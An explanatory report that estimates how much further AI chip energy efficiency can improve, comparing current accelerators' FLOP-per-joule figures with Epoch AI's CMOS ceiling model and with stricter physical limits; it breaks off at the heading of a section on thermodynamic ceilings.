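# Estimates of the remaining headroom in AI hardware performance and efficiency

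## Units, baselines and the record so far

Artificial intelligence systems run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and related accelerators, that perform multiplications and additions. For decades, each new generation of chips has done more arithmetic for the same electricity and the same money. This is partly why developers can train larger models and serve more users each year, and forecasters usually assume the improvement will continue for some time. It cannot continue indefinitely, at least with present circuits, because every operation moves electric charge and releases heat. Physicists, engineers and forecasters have published estimates of the remaining improvement that range from almost nothing to a factor of more than a million.

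Headroom is the factor by which a measure of hardware could still improve before it reaches a stated ceiling. Analysts estimate it by dividing the ceiling by a baseline, which is the value that existing hardware reaches, with both in the same unit. If the ceiling is 300 trillion operations per joule and a current chip manages 1.5 trillion, the headroom is 200. Authors often state such factors in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten, so 200 is 2.3 OOMs. The *2023 Impact Report* from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing and AI, gives a headroom of roughly 200 times for conventional chips. Two analysts who agree about the physics can still publish different headroom figures if one of them starts from an older chip or counts a different kind of operation.

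### Operations, joules and number formats

The basic unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single multiplication or addition of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A watt is one joule per second, so dividing FLOP/s by watts gives the chip's energy efficiency in FLOP per joule (FLOP/J). NVIDIA's H100, the GPU that most of the older headroom estimates use as their baseline, has a peak rate of about 9.9e14 FLOP/s (990 trillion) on 16-bit numbers and a rated power of 700 watts. That works out to 1.4e12 FLOP/J, or about 0.7 trillionths of a joule per operation.

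A FLOP/J figure is close to meaningless without a number format, which fixes how many bits each number occupies. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. (BF16 is a 16-bit variant that covers a wider range of values with less precision; manufacturers generally quote one rate for it and FP16.) Narrower numbers need smaller multiplying circuits and less data traffic, so a chip can process more of them per second within the same power. In a 2023 study of accelerator specifications, Epoch AI found that the H100 runs FP16 about 15 times as fast as FP32, though some of that gap comes from circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices rather than from the shorter numbers. This reference writes FP16/J, FP8/J or FP4/J where the format matters.

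Specification sheets give peak performance, the rate a chip would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy in every clock cycle. Delivered performance is the useful rate it achieves on a real workload. The Epoch AI study cites 20% to 70% of peak for AI training and 5% to 20% for common supercomputing tasks. Manufacturers also quote "sparse" rates, which count multiplications that the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero. Dense rates, which count only the operations the chip carries out, are the safer baseline.

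Efficiency figures for similar hardware can differ widely depending on which of these conventions is used. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (Tchakoute and Tadonki, 2026) puts the German supercomputer JUPITER at 63 billion FLOP per joule, about 22 times lower than the H100's figure, although JUPITER's GPUs belong to the same Hopper generation. JUPITER's figure is based on sustained benchmark performance in 64-bit arithmetic and the power of the whole installation, whereas the H100's is based on peak performance in 16-bit arithmetic and the power of the chip alone.

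### Where a chip's energy goes

Nearly all digital chips today use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), which builds each logic gate from two sets of transistors that work as opposing switches. One set connects the gate's output to the supply voltage and the other to ground. While the output is steady, only one set conducts, so current flows mainly when the output changes.

The output wire, together with the transistors it feeds, acts as a small capacitor. To raise a capacitance C to a voltage V, the supply has to push a charge of CV through that voltage, which takes an energy of CV². Half of this turns to heat in the transistor during charging. The other half sits on the capacitor until the output returns to zero, and then it turns to heat as well. Each full cycle of charging and discharging therefore costs

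E = C × V²

and a circuit that runs at clock frequency f, with a fraction α of its capacitance going through a cycle in each clock period, draws a dynamic power of α × C × V² × f. Because the voltage enters as a square, lowering the supply from 1.0 to 0.7 volts roughly halves the energy. For a sense of scale, a capacitance of one femtofarad (1e-15 farads) at 0.7 volts costs about 5e-16 joules per cycle. One FP16 operation on an H100 costs as much as some 1,400 of these cycles.

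Part of that energy switches the transistors inside the multipliers, adders and control logic, and part charges the wires between them. A long wire has more capacitance than a short one, so sending a number across the chip can take more energy than computing with it. Memory access also uses energy, because the chip must fetch numbers from small memories on the same silicon or from the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside it, which takes much more energy. The chip also loses energy to leakage, the current that seeps through transistors even when they are off. Leakage depends on time rather than on the number of operations, so a chip loses energy this way even while it waits for data.

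### The historical record

The best-known summary of the long-run trend is Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. He and his colleagues found that computations per unit of energy doubled about every 1.5 years from the first electronic computers of the 1940s until around 2000, a gain of roughly a hundredfold per decade. The doubling time then lengthened to about 2.7 years, which is a 13-fold gain per decade.

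The formula for switching energy explains much of the slowdown. Under Dennard scaling, designers reduced a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same proportion. Switching energy is proportional to capacitance, which falls with size, and to the square of voltage, so a 30% reduction in both size and voltage leaves 0.7³, about a third, of the original energy per switch. According to Tchakoute and Tadonki, this kept chip power roughly constant as transistors shrank. In the 2000s voltages nearly stopped falling, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak too much current when off. Shrinking transistors still lowered capacitance, but voltage reductions now saved little additional energy.

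The energy efficiency of AI chips has improved somewhat faster than Koomey's later rate. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reported that the efficiency of leading GPUs and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) had doubled about every two years, or 29-fold per decade. Meta's in-house MTIA chip was then the most efficient at 16-bit precision, at up to 2.1e12 FLOP/J. The 2023 study of accelerators found a slower doubling time of 3.0 years, but it measured FP32 and so left out most of the gain from narrower formats and matrix circuits.

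Epoch AI does not seem to have refitted the rate since. Its overview *AI energy use*, which has entries as recent as September 2026, still gives roughly 40% a year. The November 2026 edition of its dashboard *Trends in AI* tracks chip performance per dollar but shows no rate for energy. The specifications of chips released since then allow at least a rough check.

### Chips available in December 2026

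The table below gives dense peak rates and rated chip power. Rated power is usually the thermal design power (TDP), the sustained heat that the cooling system has to remove. It covers the processor and the memory in its package but not host processors, network equipment, power conversion or cooling. Most of the power figures come from Epoch AI's chip sales data. The Blackwell rates (B200 and B300) come from Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra*, and the rates for Rubin, Blackwell's successor, come from NVIDIA. Efficiency is the peak rate divided by rated power. A dash means that the chip lacks the format or that the figure is missing.

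| Chip | Rated power (W) | FP16 (PFLOP/s) | 8-bit (PFLOP/s) | FP4 (PFLOP/s) | FP16/J | 8-bit/J | FP4/J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 700 | 0.99 | 1.98 | – | 1.4e12 | 2.8e12 | – |
| NVIDIA B200 | 1,200 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 2.1e12 | 4.2e12 | 8.3e12 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 1,400 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 1.8e12 | 3.6e12 | 1.1e13 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 1,800–2,300 (unofficial) | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 1.7–2.2e12 | 7.6–9.7e12 | 1.5–1.9e13 |
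| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 960 | – | 4.6 | – | – | 4.8e12 | – |
| Google TPU 8t | not given | – | – | 12.6 | – | – | 1.0–1.9e13 (inferred) |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 500 | 0.67 | 1.3 | – | 1.3e12 | 2.6e12 | – |
| Amazon Trainium3 | not given | 0.67 | 2.5 | 2.5 | – | – | – |

(One PFLOP/s is 1e15 FLOP/s. The H100's 8-bit entry is its integer rate, which equals its FP8 rate.)

NVIDIA's specifications don't give the power of a single Rubin chip, so the table's range comes from AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a weak source that lists about 1.8 kilowatts in an efficiency mode and 2.3 in a performance mode. The chip may not hold its full peak rate in the efficiency mode, so the lower end of each Rubin range is the more cautious baseline. Rubin's dense FP4 rate is 35 PFLOP/s, and the 50 PFLOP/s often quoted for it is the sparse rate.

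For Ironwood, Google (2025) gives 4,614 TFLOP/s at FP8, but sources disagree about power. Epoch AI lists 960 watts, while Tchakoute and Tadonki list 157. The 157-watt figure would make Ironwood more efficient at 8 bits than Rubin is at 4, and it conflicts with Google's own comparison. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) puts Ironwood at six times the peak performance per watt of the earlier TPU v5p. The v5p's published 459 TFLOP/s at 540 watts is 0.85e12 FLOP/J, and six times that is 5.1e12, close to the 4.8e12 that 960 watts implies for Ironwood.

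Google's newest chips are the TPU 8t, for training, and the TPU 8i, for running finished models. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives peak FP4 rates of 12.6 and 10.1 PFLOP/s and "up to 2x" Ironwood's performance per watt, but no power rating. If the doubling compares the 8t's FP4 rate with Ironwood's FP8 rate, the 8t reaches about 1.0e13 FP4/J and draws about 1,300 watts. If it compares the chips at equal precision, the figures are 1.9e13 FP4/J and about 650 watts. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) links the claim to mixed-precision training, which fits neither reading exactly, so the table gives both results as a range.

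Trainium3's efficiency is even harder to determine, because AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* lists the arithmetic rates but no power. According to Futuriom's *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3* (2025), Amazon advertises 4.4 times the performance of Trainium2 and four times the performance per watt. The performance figure clearly compares whole servers, since the new one holds up to 144 chips against 64 in the old and each chip has 1.94 times the FP8 rate, for a combined factor of 4.4. If the performance-per-watt figure described peak FP8 arithmetic on a single chip, Trainium3 would draw only about 240 watts, half as much as Trainium2 at nearly twice the speed. That is unlikely, so the figure probably describes servers or measured workloads. Trainium3 remains the relevant Amazon baseline, since EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026) reports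 a launch target of late 2027 for its successor.

With these caveats, whether efficiency has kept up with the 40% trend appears to depend heavily on which number formats are compared. Sales of the H100 began in the third quarter of 2022, and Rubin is in full production in 2026, about four years later. Growth of 40% a year would have multiplied efficiency by 3.8 over that time. At 16 bits, Rubin is 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, a gain of 5% to 12% a year. At 8 bits, it is 2.7 to 3.4 times as efficient, a gain of 28% to 36% a year. The gain beats the trend only when each chip uses its narrowest format, FP8 on the H100 and FP4 on Rubin. Rubin is then 5.4 to 6.9 times as efficient, a gain of 52% to 62% a year. These figures compare two chips rather than fit a trend, and they rely on an unofficial power figure. The B200, whose power is less in doubt, gives a similar picture. Its gain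 over the H100 is about 19% a year at equal precision and about 60% a year when its FP4 rate is compared with the H100's FP8 rate.

Other manufacturers' chips also favour narrow formats. Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025) point out in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* that Trainium3 doubles its predecessor's 8-bit rate but leaves the 16-bit rate unchanged. Google reports a 30-fold gain in peak performance per watt from TPU v2 (2017) to Ironwood. That is 53% a year over eight years, but TPU v2 computed in 16 bits and Ironwood's headline rate is for 8. If the change of format accounts for a factor of two, the remaining 15-fold gain is about 40% a year. Designers also sacrifice speed in one format to gain it in another. Between the B200 and the B300, NVIDIA raised the FP4 rate by half, left the FP8 and FP16 rates unchanged, and cut the 64-bit rate from 40 to 1.3 TFLOP/s.

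Rubin's FP4 operations per joule are 11 to 14 times the H100's FP16 operations per joule, so a headroom estimate that compares a 16-bit ceiling with a 4-bit baseline, or the reverse, is off by more than a factor of ten from the mismatch alone.

Power figures have also begun to cover more than the chip. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA presented Rubin's headline specifications for a 100-megawatt site instead of a single chip. NVIDIA's product page lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs for such a site, which is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU with everything included. Dense FP4 efficiency for the site is then 1.4e13 FLOP/J, only slightly below the lower chip-level figure. If each GPU drew 2.3 kilowatts, only 0.2 kilowatts per GPU would remain for other processors, networking and cooling. NVIDIA therefore seems to assume that the chips will mostly run below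 maximum power, and it does expect its power management to fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget.

NVIDIA also advertises up to ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per megawatt as the Blackwell-based GB200 system. Peak FP4 operations per joule increase by a factor of only about 1.8 to 2.3 between the two chips. The rest must come from software, memory bandwidth, networking, sparsity and the choice of workload, which change how much of the peak a user gets without changing the peak.

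## The energy ceiling for conventional CMOS chips

The 200-fold headroom in Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* is based on a calculation by three Epoch AI researchers. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the least energy that an ideally designed CMOS chip would need for one 4-bit operation. Their central estimate is about 0.2 femtojoules (0.2e-15 joules), or 4.7e15 4-bit operations per joule (FP4/J), with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of five in either direction.

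The model has two terms, one for switching transistors and one for charging the wires between them:

E = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V²

In the first term, Q_S is the heat released when one transistor switches and N_T is the number of transistor switches per operation. The second term is the CV² of the previous section with the capacitance split into three factors: the capacitance per metre of wire (C_L), the average length of a charged wire (L) and the number of wires charged per operation (N).

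Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a low and a high value instead of a single best guess. The last column of the table adds the geometric midpoint, which is the square root of the product of the two values and lies halfway between them on a logarithmic scale.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q_S | Heat per transistor switch | 3e-20 to 1e-18 J | 1.7e-19 J |
| N_T | Transistor switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
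| C_L | Wire capacitance per metre | 2e-11 to 2e-10 F/m | 6.3e-11 F/m |
| L | Average length of a charged wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| N | Wires charged per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| V | Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

### Switching the transistors

The estimate of Q_S starts from the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit. This limit is k_B T ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or about 3e-21 joules at room temperature. A transistor cannot work at that energy because the random thermal motion of its electrons would keep flipping the bit. Ho and colleagues reason that storing a bit reliably takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much energy. Published analyses put the minimum energy per switch between about 3e-20 and 6e-19 joules, and Ho and colleagues rounded the upper end to 1e-18.

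The central value for Q_S is physically sensible, but thermal noise makes the low end of the range hard to defend. Frank (2005), in *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing*, starts from the textbook result that thermal motion disturbs a signal of energy E with a probability of about e^(−E/k_BT). The bottom of the Q_S range is only about 7 k_BT, which implies roughly one failure in 1,400 trials, so any large computation would need very heavy error correction. At the midpoint, about 42 k_BT or one electronvolt, the failure probability is below 1 in 10^17, close to the level that Frank considers the minimum for large-scale computing.

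Ho and colleagues estimated the number of switches from a published design for a 4-bit integer multiplier, which contains 16 AND gates (6 transistors each), 8 full adders (28 each) and 4 half adders (12 each). They reduced the total of 368 transistors to 300 because circuits designed as a whole usually need fewer parts. The lower bound of 30 switches assumes that about 10% of the transistors switch in a given clock cycle, as in a typical circuit. The upper bound of 3,000 assumes that all 300 switch and that control logic multiplies the total by ten.

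The factor of ten comes from a rough check against the H100. That chip has 80 billion transistors, runs at 1.83 GHz and performs 989 trillion FP16 operations per second, so it has about 148,000 transistors for each operation it performs per cycle. If a third of them serve FP16 arithmetic, each operation uses about 49,000 transistors, roughly ten times the perhaps 4,800 in a bare 16-bit multiplier.

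At the midpoints, the transistor term is 1.7e-19 × 300, or about 5e-17 joules per operation. A chip whose wires used no energy would reach 1.9e16 FP4/J.

### Charging the wires

The capacitance of on-chip wires per unit length has barely changed for decades. It is about 2 picofarads per centimetre (2e-10 F/m), and Ho and colleagues found almost the same value in every industry roadmap they checked between 2007 and 2022. Shrinking a wire does little to its capacitance per metre, because the neighbouring wires move closer at the same rate. A thinner wire in the same space also has more resistance, which slows the signal. Spacing the wires further apart would lower their capacitance, but signals would then have to travel further, and at the H100's clock rate even light covers only 16 centimetres per cycle.

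The other option is a better insulator. Silicon dioxide has a dielectric constant of about 4 and a vacuum has 1, so replacing the insulator can reduce capacitance by a factor of four at most. The materials closest to that limit tend to be too brittle for chip manufacturing. Ho and colleagues nonetheless set the optimistic end of the range at a tenth of today's capacitance. That would require changing the wire geometry as well as using a perfect insulator, despite the drawbacks they describe.

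Ho and colleagues derived wire length from transistor size. Dividing the H100's 700 watts by its clock rate gives the energy used per cycle. If all of that energy charged wires at one volt, and a tenth of the transistors switched in each cycle, each switching transistor would have about 240 nanometres of wire. This is five times the gate pitch (the distance between neighbouring transistor gates) of 48 nanometres in a 3-nanometre process. Ho and colleagues applied the same ratio to future transistors. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), an industry forecast, gives a gate pitch of 38 nanometres for 2037, which makes the upper bound on wire length 190 nanometres. For the lower bound, they assumed a gate pitch of 2.5 nanometres, five times a gate length of 0.5 nanometres, which is about the width of one repeating unit of the silicon crystal.

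The estimate sets the number of charged wires equal to the number of transistor switches, with at least one wire per switch. It uses supply voltages from 0.1 volts to 0.6 volts, the IRDS projection. Present chips use roughly 0.7 volts.

The midpoints give 6.3e-11 × 49e-9 × 300 × 0.06, or about 5.5e-17 joules, nearly the same as the transistor term.

### Why the model leaves out leakage

Leakage is small enough to ignore in chips built with FinFETs, which manufacturers adopted in the 2010s. A FinFET's gate wraps around a raised channel and shuts off the current far better than the gate of an older planar transistor. A planar transistor can leak around 10 nanoamperes, so 80 billion of them at 0.65 volts would waste 520 watts, most of the H100's power budget. Ho and colleagues cite a leakage of about 2e-13 amperes per FinFET, which reduces the total to 0.01 watts. With the lowest leakage they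 consider attainable, at 0.1 volts, the total would be between 4e-6 and 2.4e-5 watts.

They compared this with the power switching would use at the ceiling. A chip that performs 1e14 operations per second at 1e16 operations per joule uses 0.01 watts, hundreds of times the attainable leakage. The H100's actual peak is nearer 1e15 operations per second, which makes leakage even smaller relative to switching power. They therefore ignored leakage, on the condition that supply voltages stay high enough.

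The estimate also omits two smaller items, the energy used to store bits and short-circuit current, which flows briefly while both sets of transistors in a gate conduct and would raise the total by at most half.

### From ranges to a central estimate

Adding the two midpoint terms gives about 1.07e-16 joules per operation, or 9.3e15 FP4/J. The published efficiency is half that. Ho and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation instead of using the midpoints. The simulation draws a random value for every parameter, computes the total and repeats this many times. Each draw was uniform on a logarithmic scale, so a value was as likely to fall between 30 and 300 as between 300 and 3,000.

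The simulated average is lower because the larger term largely determines each sum. Suppose each term is either 1 or 100 units of energy, with equal probability. Both terms have a geometric midpoint of 10, so the midpoints add up to 20. But the four possible combinations add up to 2, 101, 101 and 200, which have a geometric mean of 45. Wider ranges raise the typical energy further above the sum of the midpoints.

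Ho and colleagues deliberately widened the distribution by adding random correlations between wire capacitance, wire length and voltage, reversing the direction of the correlations half the time. They suspected that these variables might depend on one another but did not know how. They call the method crude but better than assuming independence. The geometric mean was 4.7e15 FP4/J, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, which gives a one-standard-deviation range of about 9e14 to 2.4e16 FP4/J.

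The paper miscalculates the range of efficiencies from wires alone. It gives 1.5e13 to 1.3e18 FLOP/J, but the stated inputs give 2.4e13 to 1.3e19. The printed numbers match a formula that uses voltage instead of voltage squared, and the paper writes the formula that way in two places. Ho and colleagues repeat the printed range in their online summary.

The slip does not seem to have affected the main result. With voltage to the first power, the midpoint calculation would give 3.6e15 FP4/J, and random sampling can only make the geometric mean lower than that, so the simulation must have squared the voltage to get 4.7e15.

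### From 4.7e15 to "207 times"

The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so Ho and colleagues converted the ceiling to 16 bits. The simplest multiplication circuit pairs every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its energy use grows with the square of the bit width. A 4-bit multiplication needs 16 pairings and a 16-bit one needs 256, which is 16 times as many. Dividing the 4-bit ceiling of 4.7e15 by 16 gives 2.9e14 FP16/J, 207 times the H100's 1.4e12. They interpret this as a 50% chance that improvement will stop before another 207-fold gain. Their summary gives the room for improvement as 50 to 1,000 times, which is about one standard deviation on either side of that estimate.

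Real chips do not follow the square rule. For the same power, the H100 runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, while the rule predicts four times as fast. Its headroom therefore depends on the number format. The table applies the rule to the H100 and Rubin. Rubin's values are ranges because its power rating is unofficial.

| Format | Ceiling (FLOP/J) | Headroom over H100 | Headroom over Rubin |
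|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 2.9e14 | 207 | 130–170 |
| 8-bit | 1.2e15 | 415 | 120–155 |
| FP4 | 4.7e15 | – | 240–310 |

Four years of progress have therefore used up little of the estimated headroom at 16 bits. Although Rubin is a better chip than the H100, the gap between Rubin and the ceiling at 4 bits is larger than the 207-fold gap that Ho and colleagues reported for the H100.

### How low the voltage can go

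The wire term scales with the square of voltage, so the range from 0.1 to 0.6 volts accounts for a factor of 36 in energy. Swanson and Meindl calculated in 1972 that the theoretical minimum for a working CMOS gate is lower, at 36 millivolts. But below a transistor's threshold voltage, the current through it changes at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts on the gate at room temperature, so at 36 millivolts an "on" transistor passes only about four times as much current as an "off" one. Ho and colleagues judged this unworkable for complex logic and chose 0.1 volts as their lower bound.

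Simulations by Zhai, Blaauw and colleagues (2004), in *Theoretical and Practical Limits of Dynamic Voltage Scaling*, suggest that 0.1 volts is still too low. They followed a signal through a chain of 50 inverters (the simplest logic gates) at different supply voltages. Switching energy fell with the square of the voltage, but below the threshold voltage the gates slowed exponentially, so each one leaked for longer while the signal passed. Leakage overtook switching energy at 0.18 volts, and total energy was lowest at about 0.2 volts. The chain still functioned at 0.048 volts but used more energy than at 0.2. By their formula, the most energy-efficient voltage for the transistors they modelled is never below about 0.12 volts, and it gets that low only in very short circuits whose gates switch almost constantly. It is higher in less active circuits because idle gates leak without doing any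 work.

Their transistors came from a 180-nanometre process, so the exact numbers do not apply to present chips, but the same reasoning works for an ideal modern transistor. If the current changes tenfold for every 60 millivolts, the on-current at 0.1 volts is about 46 times the off-current. If a signal passes through 20 gates in each clock cycle and 10% of gates switch, every gate leaks for as long as 20 gates take to switch, and leakage energy is 20 / (0.1 × 46), or about four times the switching energy. At 0.2 volts the current ratio exceeds 2,000, and leakage energy is only about 9% of the switching energy. A chip therefore cannot combine low leakage with a 0.1-volt supply at useful speed, which weakens the case for ignoring leakage at the optimistic end of the model.

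Datta and colleagues, whom Ho and colleagues cite, argue for a higher practical minimum voltage of at least 0.5 volts. They say 0.2 volts are needed to keep leakage acceptable and another 0.3 volts to deliver enough current.

Commercial chips have already gone below that. Intel's Bitcoin-mining chip, made in a 7-nanometre process, runs at 0.355 volts, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel Details Its Bitcoin-Mining 'Bonanza Mine' Chips and 3,600-Watt Miner* gives its clock rate as 1.35 to 1.6 GHz. Such a low voltage is awkward to deliver because the current has to rise as the voltage falls. According to WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Unveils BonanzaMine, A Bitcoin Accelerator ASIC*, Intel wired 25 groups of chips in series so that they share a supply of 8.875 volts. Mining suits low voltage unusually well because 258 identical engines fill 90% of the chip and repeat one calculation. An AI chip, by contrast,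 has large memories and varied circuits, some of which tolerate low voltage poorly.

*A 95.6-TOPS/W Deep Learning Inference Accelerator* provides some evidence for AI circuits too. It describes a 4-bit test chip that NVIDIA researchers built in a 5-nanometre process. The chip performs about 3.9e13 operations per joule on a language model at its normal 0.67 volts, and 9.6e13 on a benchmark layer at 0.46 volts. The voltage change alone should improve efficiency by a factor of 2.1, and the measured gain is 2.5, though the two workloads differ. Even at the lower voltage, the chip's efficiency is a factor of 49 below the ceiling of 4.7e15 operations per joule.

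The central estimate is less sensitive to voltage than one might expect. Fixing V at 0.355 volts lowers the midpoint result from 9.3e15 to 5.9e15 FP4/J, and leaving it at 0.7 volts lowers it to 2.0e15. These figures understate the effect somewhat, because the model treats Q_S as independent of voltage, but a real transistor's switching energy falls with V².

### Wire length and overhead

The wire lengths in the model describe connections inside an arithmetic unit. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a working chip also has to move numbers over longer distances, and they chose short wires to get an upper bound on efficiency. With the model's central values for capacitance and voltage, sending one bit across the H100's die, a distance of about 28 millimetres, would use about 1.1e-13 joules, as much energy as 500 complete operations at the ceiling. Fetching a bit from memory outside the chip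 takes even more energy, and is covered separately later in this report. The ceiling therefore applies to a chip that uses each number many times close to where it is stored.

The calibration of 240 nanometres per transistor is also rough. It attributes all of the H100's power to wires, which overestimates their length, and assumes one volt, which underestimates it. At 0.7 volts, the same calculation gives about 490 nanometres.

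The table shows where the headroom comes from by putting different values into the formula. Each row changes only the quantities listed and keeps the others at their midpoints.

| Values used | FP4/J |
|---|---|
| All midpoints | 9.3e15 |
| Wire capacitance stays at today's 2e-10 F/m | 4.4e15 |
| 3,000 switches and wires per operation | 9.3e14 |
| IRDS endpoint: 190 nm, 0.6 V, today's capacitance | 2.4e14 |
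| Present wires: 240 nm, 0.7 V, today's capacitance | 1.4e14 |

With present wires and voltage, an operation that needed only 300 switches would be seven to nine times as efficient as Rubin's FP4 arithmetic. Reaching the midpoint result would take a further 66-fold improvement, which depends on better devices. In the central case, wires are a fifth of their present length, capacitance per metre is a third of its present value, and the voltage is low enough to cut energy use by a factor of eight.

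Recent work suggests that the number of switches is higher than 300. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) laid out an FP8 multiplying circuit for a 5-nanometre process, down to the position of each wire, and simulated it gate by gate on data from a real model. One multiplication with its addition used 246 femtojoules, or 123 per operation, excluding control logic and data movement. The square rule reduces this to about 31 femtojoules per operation at 4 bits, equivalent to about 1,300 switches with present wires. The NVIDIA test chip's 26 femtojoules per operation at 0.67 volts implies about 1,200.

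Neither number is exact. Manohararajah and Thangarasa work for a start-up that is designing its own chip, and their circuit adds up the products in 16 bits, so it would not shrink as much as the square rule implies. Rubin's specifications already imply 103 to 131 femtojoules per 8-bit operation for the entire package, so the figure of 123 femtojoules is specific to one circuit in one process. Still, both results point to the upper part of the range from 30 to 3,000, because the multiplier that Ho and colleagues started from does not include the circuits that sum the products. With 1,200 switches and wires per operation, the midpoint result drops to 2.3e15 FP4/J, 120 to 150 times Rubin's efficiency.

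### Earlier and stricter limits

Frank made a bottom-up estimate of this kind in 2005, before there were AI chips. He argued that a reliable signal needs about one electronvolt per electron, because any electron that escapes over its energy barrier removes part of the stored bit. The smallest logic nodes of the time used about 10,000 electrons, so a logic operation took about 1 femtojoule. At roughly 100,000 logic operations per double-precision calculation, the best possible chip of 2005 would have reached about 1e10 64-bit FLOP/J.

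Frank expected efficiency to improve by another factor of 100 from reducing signals to about 100 electrons, which looked like the minimum for ordinary field-effect transistors. Frank expected a further factor of 100 from single-electron signals, which would probably require a different device. On the historical trend, the industry would have reached the 100-electron limit by about 2015, but progress has been slower. JUPITER performs 63 billion 64-bit FLOP per joule, measured for the whole installation, which is six times the 2005 ceiling and one-sixteenth of the 100-electron limit.

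The most important difference between this estimate and the later model is probably the number of electrons per switch. The midpoint for Q_S is about one electronvolt for a whole switch, which corresponds to four or five electrons at 0.24 volts. Ho and colleagues took their range from theoretical analyses of the minimum, not from working transistors. If a switch needs 100 electrons at one electronvolt each, Q_S rises to 1.6e-17 joules, and 300 switches per operation limit the chip to 2.1e14 FP4/J, only 11 to 14 times Rubin's efficiency. The two calculations agree well when they assume the same kind of device. Converting Frank's 100-electron limit from 64 to 4 bits with the square rule gives 2.6e14, nearly the same answer. For single electrons, the conversion gives 2.6e16, close to the 1.9e16 that Ho and colleagues obtained for transistors alone.

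In *Energy efficiency limits of logic and memory* (2016), Agarwal, Cook and colleagues found that letting signals become unreliable and correcting the errors afterwards could lower the energy limit to about half that of existing approaches, though the overhead of correction grows as devices shrink further. Frank had argued that error correction cannot help, because a redundant code needs at least as much total energy for the same reliability. A factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty in Q_S.

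Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, give a much tighter estimate than the Epoch AI paper published the same year. Following the IRDS projections, they find only about a factor of two left for conventional logic by the end of the roadmap, and perhaps another factor of four before thermal noise interferes. Their conclusions give a range of 2 to 12 times by the early to mid-2030s, depending on how far voltages can fall. On the roadmap, the energy of a typical logic signal stops falling around 2030 at about 0.2 femtojoules, which is as much as Ho and colleagues allow for a complete 4-bit operation.

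Much of that energy is used outside the transistor itself. Frank and Edwards estimate that wires, stray capacitance and the need to drive several other gates raise the energy to 30 to 40 times that of the transistor channels alone. In Ho and colleagues' midpoint case, wires only double the transistor energy.

The estimates of 8 and 200 differ largely because they assume different devices. With IRDS values for wire length and voltage, the formula of Ho and colleagues gives only a 1.7-fold improvement over present wires, very close to the figure Frank and Edwards took from the roadmap. The rest of the 200 depends on devices that the roadmap does not project: transistors that switch with a few electrons, gates a few atoms long, and wires with far less capacitance. The model does not rule out such devices, which is reasonable for an upper bound. As a forecast of what manufacturers will build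 with CMOS, 4.7e15 FP4/J looks optimistic, and the lower half of its uncertainty range seems more plausible.

### Later uses and exclusions

Ho and colleagues called their model a first pass and named wires, voltage scaling and leakage as the parts that most needed work, but no full revision seems to have appeared since 2023. Other researchers still use its estimate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sets the CMOS ceiling at 5e15 FLOP/J, with a range of two standard deviations on each side (1.6e14 to 1e17 FLOP/J).

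Some citations do not match the paper. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites it, together with an older source, for a CMOS floor of about 100 femtojoules per operation. The cited paper's limit is about 0.2 femtojoules at 4 bits and 3.4 at 16 bits. Its estimate for an FP16 operation on existing hardware is about 150 femtojoules. Rubin's FP4 operations use 51 to 66 femtojoules each, which is already below the supposed 100-femtojoule floor.

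*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) supports one part of the model, since it attributes up to about half of the energy in digital CMOS to devices and half to wires. But its target for technologies beyond digital CMOS, 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation, is less efficient than what Ho and colleagues consider possible for CMOS itself at 4 bits. Much of the difference may be because the target covers whole systems, while their estimate covers arithmetic with short wires.

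The ceiling applies only to CMOS processors, which Ho and colleagues define as digital chips that represent information by electric charge, keep memory separate from logic, contain no engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes, and turn nearly all of their switching energy into heat. The definition includes FinFETs. It excludes analog circuits, optical connections, designs that compute inside the memory, and reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy in a signal instead of discarding it. A gain from any of these would not contradict the estimate. For reversible circuits, neither Q_S nor CV² is a lower bound on the heat released.

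## Ceilings set by thermodynamics rather than by present circuits

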